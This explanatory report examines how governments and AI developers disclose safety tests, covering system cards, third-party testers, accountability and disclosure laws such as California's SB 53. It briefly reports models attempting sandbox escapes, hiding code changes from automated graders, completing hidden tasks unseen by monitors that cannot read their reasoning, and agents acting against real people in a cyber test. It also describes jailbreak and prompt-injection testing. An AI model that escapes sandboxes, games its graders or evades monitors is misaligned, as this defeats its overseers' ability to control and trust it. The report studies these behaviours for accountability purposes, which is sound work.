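# Public disclosure of AI safety tests run by governments and by developers

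## What a safety test is and what can be disclosed about it

A safety test of an AI model measures whether the model can do something dangerous, such as break into computer networks or help someone make a chemical weapon, or how well its safeguards prevent such use. Most of the public debate is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Developers, government agencies and private firms all test these models. Much of the testing happens before release and is called pre-deployment evaluation. The developer often removes some safeguards from the version being tested, because refusals would hide what the model can do. Public disclosure ranges from a technical report that includes costs and known faults to a statement only that a test took place.

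### A simple test

Suppose a tester writes 40 hacking tasks. Each is a small simulated computer system with a secret string inside it, and the model succeeds if it finds the string within a fixed budget of time and money. The model gets one attempt at each task and solves 24, or 60 per cent. The developer's threshold, set beforehand, was half the tasks. A model that reaches it counts as dangerous and may go on sale only with extra monitoring, so the developer adds the monitoring and releases the model.

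Even in this toy example, the result is open to dispute because forty tasks are a small sample. If they represent a much larger pool of similar tasks, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 40), or about 7.7 percentage points, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 45 to 75 per cent. The model's true rate could therefore be below the threshold. With 400 tasks, the interval would shrink to about 55 to 65 per cent, which would remove most of the doubt. Someone who reads only "60 per cent" cannot tell whether the test used 40 tasks or 400.

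In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a study of three models from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The testers built a simulated company network called Zero Energy and left no deliberate way in. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), each model started on a machine with network access but no login credentials, and had to take administrative control of the research part of the network. Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The median successful run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Twelve successes in 12 runs are consistent with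 a true success rate as low as 78 per cent, since a model with that rate would succeed in all 12 about one time in twenty.

In practice, thresholds are also harder to apply than "half the tasks". OpenAI puts a model at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity if, among other possibilities, the model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. No single success rate can show whether a model meets that description, so someone has to judge. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, OpenAI judged that it could not rule out the Critical level for that model.

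### Who runs the tests

Developers test their own models first and know them best, but they also have a product to sell. OpenAI, for example, assembled its own set of cyber "jailbreaks", which are prompts that try to get round a model's safeguards. Its *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of these requests, against 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Private third parties offer a second opinion. The security firm Irregular gave GPT-6 Astra an average success rate of 100 per cent on simulated network attacks and 52 per cent on evading detection, compared with 94 and 51 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also reports that the model's abilities did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. In UK AISI's test, the same model took over a hardened network in every completed run. The two findings are probably compatible, because "hardened"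 can mean different levels of protection, and UK AISI's network had no human defenders and ran with one family of Windows protections switched off. Readers need the details of both tests to see this.

The case for outside testers is that developers have a conflict of interest when they test their own models. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* argues that independence matters in choosing which risks to test for, as well as in scoring the results. The argument is sound, but an outside tester who wants a model before its release still depends on the developer for access.

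The remaining testers are government agencies, two of which come up often in this subject. The British government launched UK AISI as the AI Safety Institute at its AI Safety Summit in November 2023 and placed it in the science department (AISI, *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*, 2024). UK AISI is not a regulator, and developers still decide whether to release their models, as the trade association techUK noted in 2024.

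The American counterpart, CAISI, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 (NIST, 2025). On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence"; Space.com's *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (2026) reports on the change at NASA. By October the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Anyone searching for its publications needs all three names. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its tasks, which include making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified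 evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

### Six kinds of information

A tester who publishes a safety test can release any of six kinds of information and withhold the rest.

| Kind | What it covers | In the simple example |
|---|---|---|
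| Rules | Which models need a test, what counts as dangerous, who decides | Every new model attempts the tasks; half solved is the threshold |
| Participants | The developer, the model and the testers | The company, the exact version of the model, the outside firm that ran the tasks |
| Terms of access | What the developer handed over, for how long and on what conditions | A version without refusals, for two weeks, with a right for the developer to read the findings first |
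| Methods | Tasks, tools, budgets and scoring | 40 tasks, one attempt each, success when the model finds the string |
| Results | What the model did, including its failures | 24 solved, 16 not |
| Decisions | What anyone did because of the results | Release with extra monitoring |

In May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and developers frequently supplied versions with reduced safeguards or none, as Edwards reported in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (2026). These details show that the participants and terms of access can be disclosed without any results.

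DualChem is a test of 600 chemistry questions that the data company Scale AI developed in partnership with CAISI. Scale ran about 30 frontier models on it and announced that the best answered roughly 67 per cent of the questions accurately. The results and an outline of the method are public, but the questions are not. A Scale executive explained in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that models learn the answers to widely distributed tests. The White House has not published even the rules of the framework it completed in August 2026, under which developers may submit their most cyber-capable models for government review before release.

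Terms of access are the easiest details to overlook, and leaving them out can change how readers understand a result. UK AISI disabled the Astra models' cyber safeguards for the Zero Energy test and warned that the findings do not describe the models as the public gets them. It also disclosed that it had misconfigured a router, which let the models reach internal systems they should have had to break into first. Without those two facts, readers could take "solved in every completed run" as a claim about what any paying customer could do to a well-defended company, which the test does not support.

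Safety test results can inform decisions other than whether to release a model. Help Net Security reported that after the Zero Energy result, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre urged British organisations to revisit their risk assessments. OpenAI's decisions about its own models are separate, and the record of them belongs to OpenAI.

### Transparency and accountability

A tester could publish all six kinds of information without being accountable to anyone. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. These can be formal, like a fine, or informal, like a ruined reputation. The forum need not impose them itself. An ombudsman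 who exposes mismanagement, for example, usually leaves the punishment to parliament. For Bovens, the possibility of consequences distinguishes accountability from merely providing information. Transparency gives a forum the information it needs, but information released to the general public may never be examined by a forum.

A system card, the document in which a developer reports its safety tests and its reasons for releasing a model, is a good example of transparency because the company chooses the contents and addresses them to everyone. Customers who dislike what they read can leave, but they have no right to an answer. Investors can sell their shares or press the management. Courts can order the company to produce documents and pay damages, but only once somebody has a case to bring.

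Bovens counts at least five kinds of forum that hold public bodies to account: political (ministers, legislatures, voters, the press), legal (the courts), administrative (auditors and inspectors), professional (peers) and social (interest groups and citizens). He doubts that social forums have real powers to judge and punish. UK AISI sits inside a ministry, so its staff answer to a minister, who answers to Parliament. In the United States, Congress began asking in August 2026 why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports. Anyone can also request an agency's records under the Freedom of Information Act, but no equivalent law covers a private company's files. Legislatures can summon company executives as well as agency officials, but they approve only the agencies' budgets.

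It can be unclear who answers to whom. Two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press, in the story that ABC News carried, that CAISI officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that this could lead to altered or muted findings; others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre prominence and money. On Bovens's definition, an informal line like this is a problem because outsiders cannot see who is questioning whom. He also describes a "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to an outcome that no one clearly answers for it. Pre-release tests are prone to this problem because the developer supplies the model, the agency measures it and the developer then decides what to do.

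The British government's founding paper for its institute, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, promised "publicly accountable evaluations". The value of that promise depends on the forums in which the institute can be questioned about its work. There is some evidence of good disclosure habits. In August 2026 UK AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its own cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people, and it paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) then described the changes it had made, including live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access. Some developers have published similar accounts, but Parliament can question a minister about the institute's.

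### Two senses of "voluntary"

People often call AI testing voluntary without saying whether they mean the testing itself or the publication of its results. A developer may be free to refuse a test or required to allow it, and publishing the results may be optional or required, which gives four combinations.

Taking part in a safety test and disclosing its results can each be voluntary or compulsory. Both were voluntary in the Zero Energy test, where no law obliged OpenAI to take part and UK AISI chose to publish. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, lets a large developer decide whether to use outside evaluators but requires it to publish the extent of their involvement. The developer must also follow a written framework for its own assessments of catastrophic risk and publish a summary of the results. The European Union's AI Act requires developers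 to evaluate models that pose "systemic risk" and document the results for the regulator, but it imposes no general duty to publish them.

The law can require a company to report on its own model, while a government test can be voluntary for the developer and remain unpublished, as most of CAISI's 40-odd evaluations have.

Developers who volunteer for government testing can also withdraw, and may do so under outside pressure. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* records that before the 2023 summit, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic committed to let UK AISI examine their latest models ahead of release. UK AISI still has no legal power to compel them. According to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), in September 2026 the White House reportedly asked developers to withhold new models from the British testers until American agencies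 had finished their own reviews, and access resumed only after 17 days.

Some models fall outside the scheme because an agency can test them without the developer's consent and decide for itself whether to publish the results. One example is GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026 as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download and run its trained parameters. NIST lists CAISI's assessment of it among the centre's news.

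## What developers publish voluntarily

For most frontier models, the fullest public account of the safety tests is the model card or system card that the developer publishes. Model cards and system cards began as quite different documents.

### From model cards to system cards

The model card started as an academic proposal in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). Mitchell and colleagues suggested that every trained model should come with a standard document, so that people choosing between models could compare them on fairness as well as accuracy. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) lists the nine proposed sections, which cover the model's intended use, data, measured performance and ethical caveats. The document would be a page or two long, according to *A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021). The two worked examples in the 2018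 paper were a detector of smiling faces and a classifier of toxic comments. Each did one job, so a small table could show how well it worked for different groups of people.

A general-purpose model has many uses, and its developer has to consider misuse as well as error, so the documents grew longer. Meta used the name "system card" in 2022 for an explanation of how Instagram ranks posts, and OpenAI's GPT-4 System Card of March 2023 set the pattern for frontier models. It ran to about 60 pages and described tests by more than 50 outside experts. Experts from the Alignment Research Center checked whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help, but they had access only to early versions, not the one OpenAI released.

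A model card describes what a model is for, while a system card also gives the developer's reasons for considering its release acceptable. Companies use the names loosely. Google still calls its documents model cards, and the changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 records that "model card" was corrected to "system card" on page 13.

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to publish a report with every significant new model, covering its safety evaluations, its limitations and the results of adversarial testing, but could leave out details too dangerous to publish. The promise applied to models more powerful than the current industry frontier, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. The commitments did not specify whether that frontier would stay at GPT-4's level, which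 would require a report for nearly every major model since, or move as models improved, which would require one only when a company's model took the lead.

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu (now Z.ai), signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised that before the next summit, in February 2025, it would publish a safety framework with thresholds above which it would consider a risk intolerable. Each also promised to be open about how it applied the framework, except where openness would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. Each company decides when the exception applies, and there is no penalty for breaking the commitments.

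### The system card for Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026 and published the model's *System Card* (2026) the same day. The most important tests in the card fall under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, rules Anthropic wrote for itself that tie a model's safeguards to its capabilities.

Anthropic sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it can do something similar for new ones. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as above CB-1 and below CB-2. The evidence on CB-2 comes largely from red teaming, in which specialists probe the model for dangerous help. On its Transparency Hub, which summarises its system cards, Anthropic (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 struggled to generate new ideas, sometimes misrepresented the scientific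 literature because it relied on abstracts, and made errors that a non-specialist would not notice.

Those weaknesses had already kept an earlier model, Mythos 5.1, below CB-2, and Anthropic argues that Opus 5.5 did not improve on them. Checking that argument therefore also requires Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. The Mythos 5.1 verdict in turn rests partly on comparisons with Mythos 5 and Opus 5.

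A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for AI research if it could replace the company's scientists and engineers or double the pace of its progress. Opus 5.5 scored 55.8 per cent on an internal test built from engineering problems that Anthropic's staff had solved. Anthropic thinks a model able to substitute for its research staff would score 85 per cent, but outsiders have no good way to judge whether that figure is right.

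Anthropic defines alignment risk as the risk that a model behaves in ways the company did not intend, and rates it as low. The rating was "very low" until August 2026, when the company raised it because incidents in cybersecurity testing had made it less certain. One of the new tests measures how often a model tries to escape from a sandbox, a closed computer environment in which it works. Another Claude model invents situations that tempt the tested model to escape. Opus 5.5 tried in 1.5 per cent of cases. That is about 85 per cent less often than Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (Help Net Security, 2026), which implies that the older models tried in roughly one case in ten. Anthropic classed all of Opus 5.5's attempts as low severity and noted that the model reported each one afterwards. A broader behavioural audit covered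 roughly 2,000 scenarios, according to *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026).

Some of the results are unflattering. When Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent, without the extra safeguards in its products, the model refused a smaller share of malicious requests than any other model in the comparison. It also regressed in long conversations about tracking and surveillance and about influence operations. On cybersecurity, Opus 5.5 matched or beat Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 on every evaluation in the card, though Anthropic saw no sign that it could develop new kinds of attack.

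Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names two outside testers, Frontier Design and METR. METR is a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, and it grew out of the team that tested GPT-4. METR (2026) wanted to know whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. It had access to the model for ten business days and gave it five tasks, including a constrained version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible and a test of reasoning about conceptual arguments.

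Anthropic describes METR's findings as consistent with its own view that Opus 5.5 is below the research threshold. METR is more cautious about what its work can support, calling the evaluation preliminary and stating that it did not set out to verify compliance with any particular threshold. It also did not assess the model's alignment.

| Kind of information | What Anthropic and METR published about Opus 5.5 |
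|---|---|
| Rules | Thresholds for weapons and AI research, and the 85 per cent mark on the engineering test |
| Participants | Anthropic, METR and Frontier Design; the name of the model |
| Terms of access | For METR: an unpaid agreement, ten business days, and a right for Anthropic to review and edit the summary |
| Methods | Descriptions of the tests, and whether the product safeguards were on |
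| Results | Scores and comparisons with earlier models, including some regressions |
| Decisions | Release with expanded biological safeguards and a temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks; most cybersecurity tasks go to an older model, Opus 4.8 |

This covers all six kinds of information, which few public documents about government tests do, but some details are missing. Anthropic makes the full case for the "low" alignment rating in its August 2026 Risk Report, which is public only in redacted form. The Transparency Hub describes the training data as a proprietary mix from broad categories of source, and its entry for Opus 5.5 omits the model's size and the computing power used to train it. The launch page refers to external evaluators "including" METR and Frontier Design, without making clear whether anyone else took part.

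### What the developer controls

Anthropic decided which internal tests to run on Opus 5.5 and what score would count as worrying. That freedom matters most when a test stops being informative. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews system cards, complained in *Claude Opus 5*, on the preceding Opus card, that "the autonomy evals are fully saturated and they're going on vibes". A test is saturated when models already score near the maximum, so a higher score can no longer serve as a warning. Opus 5.5's score of 55.8 per cent partly addresses his complaint, since models can still score higher on that test, but someone at Anthropic still has to decide what the score means.

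The developer also chooses which version of the model testers receive. Practice has improved since GPT-4. For an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR (2026) received the final version from OpenAI and a "railfree" version, apparently without the usual safeguards. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Anthropic likewise ran its threshold tests on Opus 5.5 without the product safeguards.

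Summaries are more selective than full cards. In the Transparency Hub's entry for Opus 5.5, Anthropic reports that monitors almost always caught the model trying to carry out a hidden task when they could read its reasoning. When they could not, Opus 5.5 succeeded 49 per cent of the time on one such test. The Opus 5.5 entry omits that figure, which Anthropic gives in the entry for Haiku 5.5, a smaller model that did much better. The omission can be defended because Anthropic's monitors do read the reasoning in practice, but the figure shows how much detection depends on that access.

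The Haiku entry also contains the refusal rates for Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 refused 81.0 per cent of harmful coding requests, and Mythos 5.1 refused 88.5 per cent. The test used 61 requests, each tried ten times, so part of the difference may come from the particular requests chosen.

Developers can change the wording of a card after publishing it. Within two weeks of publishing the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic had corrected a benchmark score from 70.7 to 70.6 per cent and added the word "frontier" to its description of an earlier commitment about "all future models" more capable than Opus 4.5. The new wording matched the original commitment, which was narrower than the card had first implied. Anthropic also corrected a wrong statement about training data in the Opus 4.5 card. A dated changelog is good practice because without one there would be no record of what the first version said.

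Publishing on launch day, as Anthropic did with Opus 5.5, is prompt by industry standards, but it means nobody outside the company and its chosen testers can object before customers have the model.

Perhaps developers have the most control over what their outside testers may publish. METR has worked under at least three arrangements this year. For Opus 5.5, METR drafted a summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR signed off on the final text. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's own post. Under the third arrangement, METR (2026) read an unredacted version of Anthropic's Sabotage Risk Report on Opus 4.6, which assesses whether the model might secretly undermine its users or developer. METR then published full reviews of two versions of the report, with an appendix on the differences between its reviews,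 and committed to publishing another if later changes to the public version materially affected its opinions.

The third arrangement gives readers the most information, because METR could compare the public argument with the evidence behind it and publish its opinion at length. The other two arrangements do not show that either company removed anything. METR disclosed the terms in all three cases, so readers can decide how much to discount the findings, but it could not tell them what an unedited text would have contained.

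### How good the disclosures are

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the most systematic attempt to measure what AI companies disclose. Academic researchers score each company on 100 indicators and add up the points. The third edition, from December 2025, covered 13 companies, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though the Index's website gives the 2025 average as 41. IBM scored 95, the highest mark in any edition, and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18.

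The drop overstates how much behaviour changed. The researchers made several indicators stricter in 2025 and scored four companies for the first time, including xAI and Midjourney, which had the two lowest scores. Without those two, the remaining 11 companies average about 45, so the pair accounts for around five of the 17 or 18 points lost. The stricter criteria explain some of the rest, but nobody can say how much without rescoring the old disclosures.

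The average score rose the year before partly because researchers asked developers for information. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) gives the average for 2023 as 37. For the 2024 edition, the researchers contacted 19 developers, and the 14 that took part supplied reports disclosing an average of about 17 items each that had not been public. These developers could presumably have released that information earlier.

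Most of the 100 indicators concern matters other than safety tests, such as training data and computing power. The 2025 edition found that companies tend to publish evaluations of capabilities and risks but disclose too little about methods, outside involvement and reproducibility. They also report poorly on whether test questions appeared in the training data, an overlap that can inflate scores. The Opus 5.5 card does better on outside involvement, but reproducing its results would still require Anthropic's internal tests.

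The Index takes whatever documents exist. In several cases in 2025 there was no document on release day.

| Product | Release | Safety document |
|---|---|---|
| Deep research, OpenAI's tool for writing reports from web sources | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 |

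Google's explanation was that the March release of Gemini 2.5 Pro was experimental, although the public could already use the model. In an open letter in August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them. OpenAI told the news site TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and would get no separate card. That is a fair reading of the 2023 commitments if the frontier moves as models improve, but a doubtful one if it stays where it was in 2023. xAI, which had signed the Seoul commitments, sold Grok 4 for six weeks without a card.

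Documents that accompany a card have also been late in 2026. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.6 was public by 6 February, but the Sabotage Risk Report did not come out until 10 February. The four-day delay was short compared with those of 2025, but customers already had the model, and the report covered one of the more serious ways it could fail.

### Arguments for and against leaving it to developers

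One reason to rely on voluntary disclosure is that developers can change what they publish quickly. Between 1 September and early October 2026, Anthropic published cards for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, and added new kinds of test as it learned of new kinds of failure. A legislature that fixed the contents of a card in advance would have trouble keeping up with such changes.

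Developers also know things that no outsider could find out. During training, Anthropic saw its models hide code changes from the automated system that graded them. It took records of those sessions and had later models summarise the work, without asking directly about the hidden changes. Sonnet 5.5 mentioned them 96.2 per cent of the time. An outside tester could not have built this test, because it required the training records and someone who had noticed the behaviour in them. Nor could an outsider have produced Anthropic's measure of how far AI has accelerated the company's research.

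Developers have an interest in reporting favorably on their own models, though Anthropic's admissions about Opus 5.5 suggest that this doesn't always lead them to hide unfavorable information. Self-interest probably biases the results more at an earlier stage, when the company chooses its thresholds and tests. Readers of the finished card see only the tests that the company chose to describe.

The lack of a common format is a more practical problem, because readers cannot tell which of two models is safer if their developers measure different things. When Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed *Claude Opus 4.5*, he compared Anthropic's 150-page card with Google's brief one for Gemini 3 Pro and noted that both companies withheld some results. In *GPT 5.5* he called OpenAI's card "stingy" beside Anthropic's and argued that all the laboratories should run the same tests. Length is a poor guide to quality,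 since a long card can disclose a bad result but make it hard to find.

Models from different developers can be tested on the same benchmark. The security company Gray Swan, UK AISI and CAISI built one for prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email that an AI agent will read. Anthropic publishes results on it for its own models and for those of other developers. Attackers given 15 attempts succeeded against Opus 5.5 in 1.0 per cent of cases and against Haiku 5.5 in 7.1 per cent. Customers can use such figures to choose between models. But Anthropic did not have to publish them, and the results for three Chinese models leave out tasks in which the model operates a computer through its screen.

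A company can also stop disclosing. The Index concluded that transparency depends mainly on how much each company chooses to care about it, and little on industry-wide incentives. Five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, finished in the middle of the 2025 table, which the Index explains by saying that big companies want to avoid embarrassment but have little reason to go further. This explanation fits the late cards, which often came out after criticism in the press. It fits IBM less well, perhaps because a company selling to cautious business customers may have incentives that a maker of consumer chatbots lacks. Since January 2026, California law has required large developers to publish certain information with each new frontier model, so part of a modern card is no longer optional for them.

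### What holds a developer to its statements

A false statement can break the law even if the developer published it voluntarily. In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a claim that is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choice, and does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

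In 2024 the FTC brought a case against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer". According to the complaint, the company had never tested whether its chatbot's work matched a human lawyer's. DoNotPay settled for $193,000. A developer that claimed a safety test it had never run could face the same kind of case. The FTC has also long treated broken privacy promises as deception, and could in principle treat a broken safety commitment the same way. A developer that ran a weak test and described it accurately would probably face little risk of an FTC case.

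Securities law gives investors similar protection. Rule 10b-5 forbids untrue statements of material fact in connection with buying or selling securities, including shares in unlisted companies. It also forbids half-truths, which are statements made misleading by leaving out a fact. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission fined two firms, Delphia and Global Predictions, a combined $400,000 under the separate law on investment advisers for false claims about their use of AI.

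Much of a system card is opinion, which is harder to challenge in court. Anthropic's statement that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low, for example, is a judgement. In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about share-offering documents, the US Supreme Court ruled that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement merely because it proves wrong. The opinion can still mislead if the company conceals facts that undercut the basis for it, so an investor suing over a safety rating would want the company's internal test records.

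Publishing nothing carries even less legal risk. In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that a pure omission, one that makes none of the company's own statements misleading, does not violate Rule 10b-5's ban on misleading statements. A developer that reports finding no critical jailbreak while knowing of one could be liable, but under that part of the rule, a developer that publishes no system card could not be, unless the gap makes something else it has told investors misleading. This gives a cautious legal department a reason to shorten a system card, or to ask for the right to approve what an outside tester writes.

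## Laws that require developers to disclose

California's disclosure law for AI developers has applied since January 2026, and laws in New York and Illinois will start to apply in 2027. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break the EU's rules. All four laws require developers to publish some information and report other information confidentially to a public authority.

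The American laws are California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53, 2025), New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). They share most of their wording. All three define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The EU's AI Act has no revenue test and presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A voluntary code of practice sets out how developers can meet the Act's safety duties.

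| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU, AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | As California | As California | Providers of general-purpose models; safety duties only where a model poses systemic risk |
| What they must publish | A safety framework (large developers) and a report with each new model | As California | As California, plus a summary and redacted copy of a yearly audit | A summary of training content; under the code, sometimes a summary of the safety report |
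| What goes only to the authority | Critical incidents within 15 days; regular summaries of risks from internal use | Incidents within 72 hours; the same summaries | As New York | Technical documentation, the full safety report, serious incidents |
| Permitted redactions | Trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety, national security, anything other laws require | As California | As California | In published summaries: sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken safeguards |
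| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each further violation | As New York | €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| In effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

### What SB 53 makes public

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework that covers ten topics, including how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, how it uses outside testers and how test results affect its decision to release a model. The law is about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction,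 committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

Developers are legally required to follow their own frameworks. This gives some force to promises that used to depend on goodwill, but the company still writes those promises and can change them if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. On a plain reading, a developer could relax a threshold, release a model under it, and tell the public about the change up to a month later.

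Frontier developers must publish the transparency report on or before the day they release the model. All of them must include basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on those uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, how far third-party evaluators were involved, and the other steps they took under the framework. A system card that contains all this information counts as the report.

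Some developers' failures to publish documents on time in 2025 would have broken these rules, though the developers could have disputed this. xAI's delay in publishing the Grok 4 model card would now be a violation if the model and the company were above the thresholds. Whether a model like GPT-4.1 is a frontier model now depends on computing power, but outsiders often cannot check this because SB 53 does not require developers to publish the figure. A company might still argue, as Google did, that a release was experimental, because SB 53 does not count a release as deployment if its primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Each large developer also explains in its own framework how it decides whether a modified model has changed enough to need a new report.

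California's SB 53 requires developers to disclose little detail. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, describes the bill as "very light-touch" and notes that it sets no particular standards for the disclosures. For example, a developer that ran a simple test of 40 hacking tasks could probably comply by stating that the model had reached the company's threshold and that the company had added monitoring. It would not have to give the number of tasks.

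California's SB 53 closes a gap in federal securities law, under which a developer that publishes nothing is usually safer than one that publishes a half-truth. It penalises large developers for failing to publish a compliant report, and for making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. Only the state's Attorney General can sue, and the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also publish the basic report, but the penalty clause does not mention them.

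### Redactions and secret reports in California

A developer may black out parts of a published document where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, but only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". It must keep the full text for five years.

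The developer makes these judgements itself, and SB 53 does not require it to send the full text to the state. The five-year rule preserves evidence for a later lawsuit but gives officials nothing to read before then. The original version of New York's RAISE Act would have let the state's Attorney General see the unredacted safety protocol, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, but the final text has no such clause.

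Some information never reaches the public, even in redacted form. Large developers must assess the catastrophic risks of using their models internally, for example to write code or do research before a release. They send summaries of these assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The office must restrict access to staff with a specific need to know.

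These summaries, reports of critical safety incidents, and employees' reports under the law's whistleblower rules are all exempt from the California Public Records Act, the state's equivalent of FOIA. The exemption covers each report as a whole, so a requester cannot use the Public Records Act to demand even the harmless pages. California's constitution requires legislators to justify such limits, and their stated reason is that the reports "may contain information that could threaten public safety" or hamper the response to an incident. This is a good reason to withhold particular details but a weaker one for exempting whole reports.

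An earlier version of the bill would have required developers to publish their risk assessments of internal models and to hire independent auditors from 2030, with a maximum penalty of $10 million. By September 2025, legislators had made the assessments confidential, dropped the audits and cut the maximum penalty to $1 million. They made these changes to answer the bill's opponents, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Anthropic supported the bill, while several industry associations opposed it or demanded further amendments.

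The amendments also narrowed some categories of "critical safety incident" to events that cause actual harm. Theft of a model's parameters and loss of control of a model count only if somebody is killed or injured. The other categories are harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and a model deceiving its developer to evade controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A developer whose AI agent broke into another company's servers would therefore have no duty to tell California unless the agent hurt someone, did enormous damage or deceived the developer in this way.

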